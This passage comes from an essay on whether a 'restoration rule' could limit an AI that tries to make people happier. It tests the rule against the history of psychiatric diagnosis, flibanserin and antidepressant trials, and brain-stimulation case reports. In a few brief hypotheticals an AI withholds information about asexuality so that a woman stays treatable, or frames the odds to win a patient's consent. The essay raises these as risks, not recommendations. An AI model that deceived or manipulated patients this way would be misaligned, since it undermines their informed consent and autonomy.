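An AI that followed the restoration rule and the 1968 manual would have been allowed to change the orientation of any gay person who consented. Many might have consented when the alternative was losing a job or breaking the law. Psychiatrists had the same permission, but their treatments didn't work, and a sufficiently capable AI's might have. *Expanding the Romantic Circle* describes conversion therapies as ineffective and capable of severe harm. Freud had warned long before 1968 that making a homosexual heterosexual was hardly more promising than the reverse.

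A diagnosis can also be used to excuse what adults do to children. In 1974 George Rekers and Ivar Lovaas published a study in which they used behavioural treatment to make a young boy act more masculine. In a statement of concern decades later, the journal's editors suggested that the research could have counted as ethical at the time, partly because psychiatrists still classed homosexuality as pathological. *The weight of harm* points out that the American Psychiatric Association had removed the diagnosis in 1973.

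According to Time, the National Gay Task Force called the trustees' decision an "instant cure". The decision would not have helped people whom an AI had already changed. Suppose an AI had made a man heterosexual in 1970, and by 1975 he wanted his old desires back. Sexual orientation disturbance covered only people attracted to their own sex, so he would have had no diagnosis, and the restoration rule would have forbidden the AI to change him back. Drescher thinks the diagnosis also allowed an unhappy heterosexual to seek treatment to become gay, but the 1973 wording doesn't support this.

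### Too little desire

DSM-III added "inhibited sexual desire" in 1980, and DSM-III-R renamed it hypoactive sexual desire disorder. DSM-IV required a persistent lack of sexual fantasies and desire that caused marked distress or interpersonal difficulty. It set no threshold, so clinicians had to judge how much desire was too little, taking the person's age and circumstances into account.

Suppose a woman wants sex once a month and her husband wants it three times a week. Each is content with their own desire, but they quarrel about the difference. Under DSM-IV, a clinician who considered once a month deficient could diagnose the wife because of the quarrels. But the quarrels would also stop if an AI reduced the husband's desire, or if each had married someone with a similar desire to their own, so they don't show which of the two, if either, has a disorder.

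DSM-5 closed part of this gap in 2013. It combined low desire and arousal problems in women into a new diagnosis, female sexual interest/arousal disorder. The diagnosis requires at least three of six signs, such as having few erotic thoughts or little pleasure during sex, for about six months. The woman herself must be distressed, and wanting less sex than her partner isn't enough. Under these criteria, the wife in the example wouldn't be diagnosed unless the quarrels made her unhappy about her own lack of desire, though in time they may well do so.

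DSM-5 also exempts people whose lack of desire is better explained by their identifying as asexual, which usually means feeling little or no sexual attraction to anyone. For women, this applies to a lifelong lack of desire. The exemption is sensible and avoids repeating the mistake made with homosexuality, but it depends on how people describe themselves. Two women may have lacked desire all their lives and be equally unhappy about it, but if only one has come across the word "asexual" and uses it for herself, an AI limited to treating disorders could treat only the other. If it told the other woman about asexuality, she might recognise herself in the description and no longer qualify for treatment, so an AI that expected treatment to make her happier would have a reason not to mention it.

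### The flibanserin trials

Researchers first developed flibanserin as an antidepressant. It didn't work well enough, but some participants reported more sexual desire. In three later trials, called VIOLET, DAISY and BEGONIA, premenopausal women with hypoactive sexual desire disorder took 100 mg of flibanserin or a placebo for 24 weeks. *Sexual Health in Menopause* reports that, in a pooled analysis, the drug increased desire and reduced distress. The trials also counted "satisfying sexual events". In BEGONIA these rose by 2.5 a month with flibanserin and 1.5 with the placebo, so most of the improvement would probably have happened without the drug.

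A 2016 meta-analysis led by Loes Jaspers included unpublished trials and found a smaller effect. Across eight trials with 5,914 women, flibanserin added about half a satisfying sexual event a month compared with a placebo, or one extra event for about every 60 nightly tablets. It also made dizziness and sleepiness about four times as likely and roughly doubled the chance of stopping because of side effects. On average, women rated their overall improvement as minimal or none.

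Other reviews disagree about whether there is any benefit. *Women and Men's Perspectives on the Factors Related to Women's Dyadic Sexual Desire* cites a meta-analysis of ten trials that found no significant difference from placebo, while *Psychological Treatment of Low Sexual Desire in Women* cites three reviews that found modest benefits. The most likely explanation is that the effect is real but small. Ashour (2026), in *Clinical trial evidence on emerging pharmacological therapies for hypoactive sexual desire disorder*, still describes the evidence from individual drug trials as heterogeneous.

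The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected flibanserin in 2010 over concerns about its efficacy and safety, as *Bremelanotide for Treatment of Female Hypoactive Sexual Desire* recounts, and again in 2013. In 2015 it approved the drug for premenopausal women with "acquired" and "generalized" hypoactive sexual desire disorder, meaning that they had once felt more desire and that the problem wasn't limited to one partner or situation. Psychiatric News' *FDA Approves First Treatment for Sexual Desire Disorder in Women* describes the boxed warning that drinking alcohol with the drug could cause severe low blood pressure and loss of consciousness. DSM-5 had stopped listing this disorder for women two years before the approval, so an AI that used the DSM to diagnose and the FDA's approvals to choose drugs would have had to reconcile the two.

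On 15 December 2025 the FDA extended flibanserin's approval to postmenopausal women under 65 (Clarke, 2025, *FDA approves flibanserin for hypoactive sexual desire disorder in postmenopausal women*). The extension relied on two randomised trials published in 2014 and 2017, according to NEJM Clinician. The first had 950 participants. Canada's approval covers postmenopausal women only up to 60, according to *Sexual Health after a Breast Cancer Diagnosis*.

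The requirement that the loss be acquired seems to suit the restoration rule, because an AI could aim for the woman's own earlier level of desire. But if desire usually declines with age, a woman of 60 may have typical desire for her age and still miss the desire she had at 35. On Boorse's theory she would have no disease, and restoring her earlier desire would be enhancement.

### A disorder or a relationship

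Some researchers think low desire is a fault in the brain. *A rapid and sensitive UPLC-MS/MS method for the determination of flibanserin* infers a biological dysfunction from brain scans in which women with the diagnosis showed less activity in certain areas while watching pornography. That doesn't follow, because people's brains probably respond less to anything that doesn't interest them. If someone bored by football showed less activity while watching a match, that wouldn't mean they had a disorder.

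Critics of drug treatment argue that the relationship is often the cause of low desire. *Women and Men's Perspectives* suggests that low desire may be a matter of communication, which psychological treatment could improve. *Psychological Treatment of Low Sexual Desire in Women* cites a meta-analysis in which such treatment reduced symptoms by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. But the comparison group was women on a waiting list, who had no placebo to raise their expectations, so this result isn't comparable with flibanserin's. The success of therapy also doesn't show that a relationship caused the problem, since therapy helps people with depression too.

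The requirement that low desire be generalised is meant to exclude relationship problems. It is hard to apply to a woman who has been with the same man for twenty years, because nobody knows how she would feel about someone else. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2014), in *The Medicalization of Love*, retell a story about a psychiatrist who asked a patient how her antidepressant was working. She said she felt much better and was still married to the same alcoholic, but now found him tolerable. A more effective drug for desire could have a similar result. If a woman has stopped wanting a husband who treats her badly, her loss of desire may show that her mind is working well, and an AI that restored it would make it harder for her to leave.

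### Too much desire

The psychiatrist Martin Kafka proposed a diagnosis of hypersexual disorder for DSM-5, based on recurrent and intense sexual fantasies, urges and behaviour, but the American Psychiatric Association rejected it. The WHO accepted a different diagnosis, compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, for ICD-11. Its main criterion is a persistent failure to control sexual impulses, such as continuing the behaviour despite serious consequences. The behaviour must also cause marked distress or significant impairment. A person with strong desires who can control them doesn't qualify, and distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval isn't enough.

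Of the diagnoses discussed here, this one probably suits the restoration rule best. Its criteria don't require a normal amount of desire, and they exclude people who are distressed only because they were taught to be ashamed. An AI could aim to restore a man's control over his impulses and let him decide how to use it. It would still have to distinguish someone who can't stop from someone who regrets each affair afterwards but wants the next one when the chance arises. This approach doesn't help with low desire, where there are no impulses to control.

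### Drugs for love

Drugs might also strengthen or weaken romantic attachment. Earp and colleagues describe experiments on a species of vole that forms lasting pairs. Injecting the hormone oxytocin into a vole's brain can make it bond with a partner before they have mated, and blocking oxytocin can prevent a bond from forming. In people, oxytocin taken as a nasal spray seems to strengthen some signs of attachment. Earp and colleagues imagine a married couple who take it under a counsellor's supervision to communicate better. Neither spouse has a disorder, so the restoration rule would forbid an AI to give them the spray, even if both wanted it.

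Earp and colleagues take the welfarist view and would let people get help without a diagnosis. They describe hypoactive sexual desire disorder as an invention and worry that drug companies could promote a "hypoactive love disorder" next. If people could get help without a diagnosis, nobody would need to invent one. But an AI trying to make people happier would also no longer need a diagnosis before changing whom they love.

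In *Normality, Therapy, and Enhancement* (2015), Alberto Giubilini argues that people who accept therapy but oppose enhancement can't apply a value-free and non-arbitrary notion of therapy to love. For example, a couple's passion may fade after seven years. If fading is normal, reviving their passion with a love drug is enhancement, but if lifelong passion is normal, a great many couples are ill. Averages wouldn't settle which is normal, because people who value lifelong passion don't value it for being common.

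In *The medicalization of love and narrow and broad conceptions of human well-being* (2014), Sven Nyholm argues that love is part of a good life and not just a means to health. An AI that valued love only for its medical benefits could replace it with anything that kept people equally healthy.

Some existing drugs may weaken desire. *Sexual dysfunction associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in adults with depression* pooled trials of the most common type of antidepressant. People taking these drugs were less likely to report sexual satisfaction than people taking a placebo. More of them also reported reduced desire, but that difference could have been due to chance. An AI might therefore restore a patient's mood with a drug that also pushes their sexual function below normal, and the restoration rule doesn't settle whether that is allowed.

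A drug that ended love could help someone leave a violent partner, although Earp and colleagues cite critics who would first alert the authorities and find the victim legal and social support. The same kind of drug could be used against gay people. Bradfield (2021), in *Sexual identity or religious freedom*, asks whether conversion therapy could ever be permissible if new technology made it safe and effective. He reports that conversion therapy persists in over 60 countries and that children are particularly vulnerable to coercion. Even adults' consent wouldn't entirely remove the danger. *Expanding the Romantic Circle* warns that an effective treatment could shrink queer populations and leave those who refused it more isolated, which would put more pressure on them to accept.

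In a later reply to their critics, Earp and colleagues called for careful regulation of love drugs. The restoration rule would provide some regulation, since an AI using the current DSM wouldn't be allowed to change a gay teenager's orientation at their parents' request. But a government that wanted such "cures" could tell the AI to use a different manual.

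## Drug trials in healthy people and in patients

With the right drug, an AI following the restoration rule might not need to be told where normal function ends. If an antidepressant lifted low mood but had no effect on normal mood, an AI limited to that drug couldn't raise anyone's mood above normal, even if its diagnoses were poor. Researchers have given antidepressants to people who aren't depressed, and the results provide some evidence on whether such drugs exist.

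### Two models of drug action

Moncrieff and Cohen (2006), in *Do Antidepressants Cure or Create Abnormal Brain States?*, contrast two models of how psychiatric drugs work. On the disease-centred model, an antidepressant corrects a brain abnormality that causes depression, much as insulin makes up for a deficiency in diabetes. On the drug-centred model, which they prefer, the drug puts anyone who takes it into an altered state, and some features of that state happen to relieve symptoms. Alcohol, for example, makes people with social phobia less inhibited without correcting a shortage of alcohol.

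If the disease-centred model is right, antidepressants should do little for healthy people, who have no abnormality to correct. Moncrieff and Cohen accept that the drugs don't seem to lift healthy volunteers' mood, but argue that they may not specifically lift patients' mood either. Trials often use the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates a patient's symptoms, and the drugs improve scores by only about two points more than placebos do. The questions on sleep, anxiety and agitation are worth up to 16 points in total, so a drug that merely sedated people could produce a two-point difference. Patients may also guess from side effects that they are taking the real drug, which would raise their expectations.

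Sedation probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2016 Fredrik Hieronymus and colleagues reanalyzed drug companies' trials of SSRIs, the most widely used antidepressants, using only the Hamilton question about depressed mood. The drugs beat placebo in 29 of 32 comparisons on that question, but in 14 on the total score. *A mega-analysis of fixed-dose trials reveals dose-dependency and a rapid onset* reports that low doses worked better than placebo but less well than the best doses, and that at least some SSRIs outperformed placebo within a week. These results don't show that the drugs correct an abnormality, because a drug that dulled every feeling would also lower the score for depressed mood.

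If the drug-centred model is right, antidepressants don't return a brain to normal function, and an AI that applied the restoration rule to how a drug works would have to refuse to prescribe them. The AI's designers would do better to judge a drug by its results, because a treatment can help without repairing the underlying problem, as a crutch helps someone with a broken leg.

### A drug that stops working at normal mood

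A drug's effect is state-dependent if it depends on the condition of the person who takes the drug. Aspirin, for example, lowers a fever but hardly changes a normal temperature. It does this without curing the cause of the fever, so an antidepressant's effect could be state-dependent even if Moncrieff and Cohen are right that the drug corrects nothing.

Suppose normal mood is 100 on some scale, and each course of a state-dependent drug closes half the gap between a patient's mood and normal. A patient who starts at 60 rises to 80, then to 90, and reaches 99.96 after ten courses. A drug that adds 20 points per course would also take the patient to 80 after one course, but ten courses would take them to 260. If an AI misdiagnosed a woman whose mood was already normal as depressed and treated her with the first drug for years, her mood would stay the same.

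The restoration rule would be much easier to implement with drugs that stop working at normal mood. Designers can't enforce the rule with a list of banned tools, but they could with a list of permitted drugs if it included only drugs of this kind. They would still have to stop the AI from inventing new drugs or using electrodes.

State-dependence would give the rule an upper limit but wouldn't tell the AI whom to treat. Grief also lowers mood, so a drug that raised all low mood to normal would shorten a widow's mourning as readily as it relieved depression.

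### Antidepressants in healthy volunteers

In *Effect of Clinical Doses of Fluoxetine on Psychological Variables in Healthy Volunteers* (1998), Gelfin, Gorfine and Lerer gave 15 people a daily capsule for ten weeks. It contained a placebo for the first and last two weeks, and fluoxetine (Prozac) for the six weeks between, mostly at the usual dose of 20 mg. The volunteers' mood, anxiety, well-being and personality scores showed no effect of the drug, and none of them could say exactly when they had been taking it. Gelfin and colleagues concluded that SSRIs such as fluoxetine lift mood only in people who have symptoms to treat.

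Brian Knutson and his colleagues reached a different conclusion in the same year. They randomly assigned 51 healthy volunteers to 20 mg of paroxetine, another SSRI, or a placebo for four weeks. People on paroxetine reported less hostility and fewer negative feelings in general than the placebo group, but no more positive ones. They also cooperated better with a partner on a puzzle after one week, but this difference had disappeared by the fourth. The changes were larger in people with more of the drug in their blood. The volunteer with the highest level reported being in a good mood and no longer thinking about good and bad, which seems unlike normal function.

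A letter about the two trials, *Alteration of Personality by Serotonergic Intervention*, objected that neither had checked whether any changes lasted after people stopped taking the drug. It concluded that researchers were still very far from knowing whether these drugs alter personality.

Later reviews found a similar pattern. Serretti, Calati and colleagues (2010), in *Antidepressants in healthy subjects*, pooled the trials and found no difference between SSRIs and placebo in mood or anxiety symptoms, but fewer negative feelings on SSRIs. If that is right, the drugs' effects do not depend entirely on whether a person is ill. Fear and irritation are often useful to a healthy person, and a drug that reduces them alters a mind that had nothing wrong with it.

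Repantis, Schlattmann and colleagues (2008), in *Antidepressants for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals*, found 135 articles on healthy people, but most of the trials gave only a single dose. Fourteen studies of repeated doses had usable data on mood. They showed no reliable effect at the first two assessments and a benefit of 0.51 standard deviations at the last, which would put the average person on the drug above about 70 per cent of people on placebo. Repantis and colleagues say both that antidepressants seem able to heighten mood in healthy people and that there is little evidence for this.

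Their second statement is safer. The "mood" category included anxiety, aggression, personality and behaviour towards a roommate, so the 0.51 may have little to do with cheerfulness. Figures from many trials that found no effect were also unpublished, which probably made the pooled effect look larger than it is. The review also gives a rise in mood of 0.13 a day. Over the average 17 days of treatment, that would add up to more than 2 standard deviations, which doesn't fit the review's estimate of 0.51.

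A more recent trial suggests that a drug can change how people respond to rewards without changing their mood. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave 32 volunteers 20 mg of the SSRI escitalopram and 34 a placebo for about 26 days. In two learning tasks, rewards had less influence on the choices of people taking the drug. They also had more difficulty reaching orgasm (a difference of 0.68 standard deviations), but the groups didn't differ reliably on the other questionnaires. Langley and colleagues suggest that the weaker response to rewards may be the emotional "blunting" that patients on SSRIs often report. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, which probably used the same volunteers, found that the drug also reduced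 learning from punishment.

If an AI gave such a drug to a healthy person by mistake, the drug wouldn't raise their mood, but it might make success and failure matter less to them. Because this could harm them, the AI would still need an accurate diagnosis.

*A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* reports a change in the opposite direction. In 64 healthy volunteers, an SSRI strengthened the tendency to process rewards positively, which might improve mood after a delay. This is similar to the earlier theory that mood affects how good each reward seems. If the drug does this in everyone, healthy people might benefit too, but only after most trials would have ended.

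### What these trials could have missed

Most of the trials were too short. Antidepressants usually take several weeks to reach their full benefit in depressed patients, but Repantis and colleagues found only 17 trials that lasted more than two weeks. The trials were also too small. In 2018 Andrea Cipriani and colleagues estimated, from 522 trials, that antidepressants beat placebo by about 0.3 standard deviations in depressed patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of that size in healthy people, a trial would need about 175 people in each group. Langley and colleagues had about 33 in each, enough for the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. So even if the drugs worked as well in healthy people as in patients, a typical trial would probably report no effect on mood.

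Scales designed for patients can also miss an improvement in healthy people. Gelfin and colleagues' volunteers scored close to zero on the Hamilton scale before taking the drug. Zero means no symptoms, so a volunteer who became ecstatic would have received the same score, unless the ecstasy caused agitation or insomnia. This can't explain all the results, because the volunteers also marked their mood on a 10-centimetre line and rated their enjoyment of life. Those measures make a large lift in mood unlikely, at least at the usual dose over six weeks.

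An AI trying to make people happier wouldn't have to keep to the usual dose, and these trials provide little evidence about what happens above it. Moncrieff and Cohen offer some reassurance. They report that drugs that produce euphoria need rising doses to keep working and leave people feeling worse after stopping, and they found no compelling evidence that any drug lifts mood for long. But they were describing the drugs available in 2006, and an AI might design different ones.

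### Drug benefit and the severity of depression

If antidepressants are state-dependent, they should help severely depressed people more than mildly depressed ones. In 2010 Jay Fournier and colleagues tested this by pooling the records of 718 patients from six trials of paroxetine or imipramine, an older antidepressant. The drugs' advantage over placebo was 0.11 standard deviations in patients who started with a Hamilton score of 18 or less, 0.17 in those who scored 19 to 22, and 0.47 in those who scored 23 or more.

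Larger analyses have produced conflicting results on whether antidepressants help more when depression is more severe. In 2016 Jonathan Rabinowitz and colleagues analysed 10,737 patients from 34 trials and found that the drugs' benefit didn't depend on initial severity. In 2022 Marc Stone and colleagues analysed data on 73,388 patients from 232 trials, which companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 1.75 points on the Hamilton depression scale, and it increased with severity. The relationship is therefore probably real, but Fournier's small sample may have exaggerated it.

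This is still weak evidence that a drug raises mood only as far as normal. Everyone in these trials had a diagnosis of depression, so nobody started at normal mood, and researchers have to guess the drug's effect there by extending the trend. The scale may also create some of the trend, because a patient who starts at 12 points can lose at most 12, and similar patients on placebo may lose most of those points too.

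Even if Fournier's figures were exactly right, they would be awkward for the restoration rule. They suggest that the drugs do very little for people who are mildly depressed but still some way from normal. An AI limited to these drugs couldn't raise anyone above normal mood, but it would also fail to help many of the people it was allowed to treat.

Benefits also vary widely around the average. Stone and colleagues estimated that 24.5 per cent of people on a drug had a large improvement, compared with 9.6 per cent on placebo. The drug itself may therefore have made a large difference to only about one patient in seven. As with flibanserin, most of the improvement on the drug also occurred on placebo.

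### Sleep deprivation and ketamine

Staying awake all night can relieve depression, but it usually makes healthy people feel worse. A 2017 meta-analysis of 66 studies, led by Elaine Boland, found that about half of depressed patients improved after sleep deprivation, often within a day. The improvement seldom lasts. A 1990 review by Joseph Wu and William Bunney reported that 83 per cent of unmedicated patients who had improved relapsed after they next slept.

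People know whether they have slept, so sleep deprivation can't be tested against a proper placebo, and patients who hope for a cure may respond differently from volunteers who expect a miserable night. Sleep deprivation can also raise mood above normal. When Cristina Colombo and colleagues used it to treat 206 people with bipolar depression, about 5 per cent became manic and another 6 per cent had a milder form of mania. An AI that relied on sleep deprivation to enforce its limit would have pushed about one in nine of these patients past it.

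Ketamine, an anaesthetic that can relieve depression within hours, also seems to have opposite effects in patients and healthy people. In 2019 Allison Nugent and colleagues gave 35 depressed people and 25 healthy volunteers an infusion of ketamine (0.5 mg per kilogram) on one occasion and a placebo on another. After ketamine, the depressed people improved, while the healthy volunteers had slightly more depressive symptoms than before for up to a day.

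The volunteers' result is less impressive than it seems. They had almost no symptoms at the start, so their symptom scores could hardly do anything but rise, and tiredness after an infusion can count as a symptom. People also take ketamine for pleasure, so it clearly affects normal mood while it lasts. Its antidepressant effect over the following days may depend on a person's starting state, but its immediate effects do not, and an AI could produce pleasure by repeating the dose.

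The evidence supports the modest claim that a treatment's effect on mood depends partly on whether the person is depressed. Ordinary antidepressants are poor tools for wireheading, and some treatments help depressed people but make healthy people feel worse. But no treatment has reliably been shown to lift every depressed person to normal and then stop, and nothing in the drug trials suggests that electrodes would do so.

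### "Better than well"

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer made the best-known case that antidepressants can take people above normal. As Repantis and colleagues summarise the book, some of his patients wanted to stay on Prozac after they had recovered because they felt "better than well". Shy people had become assertive, and people with low self-esteem had become confident. Kramer called using drugs this way "cosmetic psychopharmacology". One patient, whom he called Tess, stopped taking the drug when she was well and told him some months later that she was no longer herself.

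Gelfin and colleagues contrast their results with Kramer's and point out that all his patients had sought treatment. Some may still have had mild symptoms that the drug relieved, and Kramer had no placebo group to show how many would have become more confident anyway. Recovery from a long depression can itself feel like becoming a new person. But Kramer was describing a few striking responses, and a trial of 15 people could easily miss a change that occurs in one person in twenty.

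A later trial in patients gives some support to Kramer's view that an antidepressant can do more than relieve depression. According to *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*, a news item from the US National Institute of Mental Health, paroxetine may change personality directly rather than by lifting mood. Tony Tang and his colleagues compared patients on paroxetine with patients on placebo whose depression had improved as much. Those on paroxetine reported that their neuroticism (a tendency to negative feelings) fell nearly seven times as much and their extraversion rose 3.5 times as much. The trial doesn't show that the drug would do the same for someone who had never been ill.

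The restoration rule works badly in Tess's case. If she was unassertive before her depression, Prozac made her more confident than she had ever been, and an AI following the rule should have taken that confidence away. But the same pill also relieved her depression, so the AI would have to choose between leaving her depressed and giving her the extra confidence, and the rule provides no way to decide which matters more.

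### McHugh's letter and Stein's three patients

In a letter of 27 May 2003 (Kass and McHugh, *Exchange of Letters on Medicalization*, 2003), the psychiatrist Paul McHugh warned Leon Kass, the chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, that the nature of psychiatric drugs does little to limit their use. An antibiotic attacks the cause of an infection, so doctors have no reason to give it to people without one. Most psychiatric drugs act on symptoms, as aspirin does, and the DSM also defines disorders by their symptoms. McHugh thought that the use of such drugs for such disorders would inevitably spread until there was "a pill for every vexation". A drug that relieves low mood may work for mourning as well as melancholia, and a drug that relieves anxiety may work for stage fright as well as panic disorder.

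Even a perfectly state-dependent drug wouldn't answer this, because McHugh was worried about people whose low mood is itself normal.

McHugh proposed sorting psychiatric conditions into four classes: diseases of the brain, destructive behaviours that involve choice, vulnerable temperaments, and distress caused by life events. An AI could then reserve drugs mainly for the first class and offer company and conversation to a widow, whose distress belongs to the fourth. Kass liked the scheme but doubted that it would restrain anyone. People in all four classes would still go to a doctor and expect a cure, and including grief in a medical classification might encourage them. He also thought McHugh blamed the drugs too much, since psychiatrists had treated guilt, stress and sexual orientation as medical matters even without drugs for them.

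In his reply, McHugh used lithium as an example of a treatment that helped show which conditions are diseases. He argued that because a simple chemical element relieved manic depression, the problem had to lie in the brain and not in how patients managed their lives. This seems too quick, since a good response to a drug doesn't prove that the patient had a disease, as with aspirin and fever.

In *Psychopharmacological enhancement: a conceptual framework* (2012), the psychiatrist Dan Stein doubts that any universal rule can separate treatment from enhancement. He describes three people. Adam, 20, has such severe social anxiety and depression that he can't study or look for work. Beth, 24, managed well as a secretary in a small town, but since moving to a larger company in the city she has found group work so distressing that she often thinks of quitting. Cliff, 28, is shy and stumbles over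 presentations at his marketing firm. He has read that paroxetine helps with social anxiety disorder and wants to try it.

Stein would treat Adam and thinks the evidence supports medical treatment for Beth too. For Cliff, he would weigh the likely benefits and harms together with Cliff's own values, such as how much he prizes self-improvement over accepting his temperament. The facts are thin. Stein finds insufficient evidence that SSRIs improve healthy people's well-being, notes that people with mild problems respond strongly to placebos, and warns that the drugs can push predisposed people into a mild form of mania. He still wouldn't rule out a trial, because a supposed enhancement sometimes turns out to be a useful treatment. (Stein discloses funding from several drug companies, including GlaxoSmithKline, which makes paroxetine.)

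Under the restoration rule, Cliff could not get the drug unless someone diagnosed him with social anxiety disorder, so he would have a reason to exaggerate his distress. Stein's approach avoids this and suits Cliff, who can describe what he wants, try the drug and stop if it doesn't help. It also requires the prescriber to judge each case well. An AI could estimate the chance of benefit better than most doctors, but if its goal is to make people happier, it has a reason to describe the odds in whatever way will get Cliff to agree.

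## Case reports of patients made very happy by brain stimulation

Antidepressants take weeks to work and seem to do little for people whose mood is already normal. By contrast, an electrode in the brain's reward system can make someone euphoric soon after a doctor turns up the voltage. The few doctors who have used such electrodes have therefore had to decide how happy a patient should be, and in two published cases the patient disagreed.

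### How doctors set the strength

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes in the brain and connects them to a stimulator in the chest. *Losing Meaning* describes a remote control that turns the device on and off and changes its settings. Most patients have Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, puts their number at more than 35,000, compared with 60 to 100 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which involves intrusive thoughts and rituals that people feel driven to repeat.

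*Disruption of parkinsonian brain oscillations* (2025) explains that after the operation, a clinician chooses the strength, frequency and length of the electrical pulses and adjusts them at follow-up visits. The clinician can see whether a tremor has stopped, but has to ask the patient about mood.

Doctors also disagree about what the stimulation should do. In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a 2018 book, the science writer Lone Frank interviews two of them. The neurologist Helen Mayberg thinks depression is a kind of mental pain. To remove it, she stimulates area 25, a small brain region that seems to be overactive in depressed people. She says this takes patients "from minus 10 to 0", after which their lives are their own responsibility. The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer thinks the central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure, and he stimulates the reward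 system.

If Mayberg is right, an AI following the restoration rule would have a natural point at which to stop, when the pain had gone. She also thinks her treatment would do nothing for someone whose life merely isn't good enough, which would make it like the state-dependent drugs described earlier. This is a prediction, since her patients were all severely depressed. If Schlaepfer is right, the treatment has to add pleasure, and somebody has to decide how much.

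### A patient who wanted to be a little happier

Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012), in *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, discuss a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and an anxiety disorder. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, and his symptoms had improved a good deal. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives these results:

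| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts his ecstasy was almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also avoid draining the $5,000 battery too quickly. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but needed to be "a little happier" over the coming weeks. He asked for a higher voltage, and Synofzik refused.

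The man was being treated for obsessions and anxiety, not for low mood, and at 4 volts he had no anxiety. An AI told to remove his anxiety would have chosen that setting, which made him feel high. To choose 3 volts, it would have needed a limit on happiness and the knowledge that healthy people are sometimes anxious. Synofzik had no measurement that supplied either, so he and the patient chose a setting that seemed ordinary to them.

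Synofzik told the man that permanent rapture might not be healthy, that mood should be able to rise and fall, and that good events should be able to feel good. This fits theories that mood is useful because it responds to events. But the man hadn't asked for permanent rapture. The argument is strong against 4 volts and weaker against a setting slightly above 3, provided that his mood still rose and fell. Even a small change risked a large effect, since his rating had jumped from 3 to 10 between 2 and 4 volts.

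Synofzik and colleagues also argue that a patient's wish doesn't oblige doctors to go beyond established therapeutic levels, just as patients don't calibrate their own pacemakers. Frank replies that everyone is an expert on their own mood, whereas few people understand heart rhythm. The comparison is also weak because nobody can work out how much happiness a person needs in the way a cardiologist can work out how much blood a body needs.

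Synofzik and colleagues don't think extra happiness is wrong in itself, and they find no convincing objection in principle to using brain stimulation to enhance healthy people. They object that nobody has shown a benefit, the harm could be severe, and the cost is high. Nautilus reports that the device costs $20,000 and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000. These objections are good reasons not to operate on a healthy person. They matter less for a man who already had the electrodes, although a higher voltage could still have made him manic.

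The man soon stopped coming for check-ups, so nobody knows whether he found another doctor to turn up the voltage, or whether that would have made him better off.

Giving patients full control over their stimulation can harm them. Nautilus describes a case from 1986 in which doctors gave a middle-aged American woman an electrode for chronic pain and let her adjust the current. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button at nearly full power. She neglected her family and her hygiene, disturbed her heart rhythm several times and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Limiting the strength and duration of stimulation might have prevented much of this without anyone having to define normal pleasure.

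### A patient who was happy but still ill

Schermer takes her case from a 2007 interview that the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys gave to a Dutch newspaper. He was treating a young woman with OCD using brain stimulation. At one setting her compulsions did not improve, but she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave the device as it was because she finally felt well. Denys told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and turned it off. He thought doctors should relieve suffering and not start "trading happiness".

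Denys was applying something close to the restoration rule. Schermer asks whether the principle that doctors treat disease really settles the case, and finds that the answer depends on the definition of health:

- On Boorse's and Daniels's accounts, the woman was no healthier, because her compulsions continued.
- On Nordenfelt's, the current may have made her healthier if happiness was one of her vital goals, which would hardly be strange.
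- On the World Health Organization's, which includes well-being, she may have become healthier even though her disorder hadn't changed.

Schermer doesn't think the broader definitions are obviously better. Under Nordenfelt's definition, an athlete who longs to be a great high jumper and fails would be unhealthy, and gene therapy to strengthen her muscles would be treatment. But Denys's principle supports his decision only if one already accepts a narrow definition.

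Even on Boorse's definition, the answer could depend on the diagnosis. Schermer notes that the woman's happiness might have been relief from a depression that accompanied her OCD, or a symptom of mania. If it was relief from depression, an AI following the restoration rule could have left the device on until her mood was normal. If it was mania, the AI should have turned the device down. Denys mentions neither depression nor mania in the remarks Schermer quotes.

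Schermer accepts other reasons to limit what doctors do. Neurosurgeons' time is scarce, doctors have no training in how people should live, and patients may lose trust in a profession that takes on unfamiliar work. Scarcity and cost would matter less for an AI, but trust would matter more, because people would have good reason to fear a system that could change so many minds.

Instead of applying the disease test, Schermer asks whether the stimulation improved the woman's life and whether her request was autonomous. If well-being is only pleasant feeling, it clearly did. Schermer rejects that view using Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like. Nozick thought people would refuse to spend their lives attached to it because they want to do things and live in contact with reality. The electrode is cruder than the machine because it causes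 a feeling without giving her any reason for it.

Schermer adopts the philosopher L. W. Sumner's account of well-being, because a purely objective test would leave out the patient's own view. On Sumner's account, a person's life goes well if they find it satisfying and judge that it is going well, provided they know the facts and judge by their own values. Schermer expects that the woman would probably conclude her life hadn't improved once she understood that the current caused her happiness and that her compulsions remained. That seems doubtful. She asked Denys to leave the settings alone, so she evidently knew what was making her happy. Schermer does allow that she might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to realistic misery.

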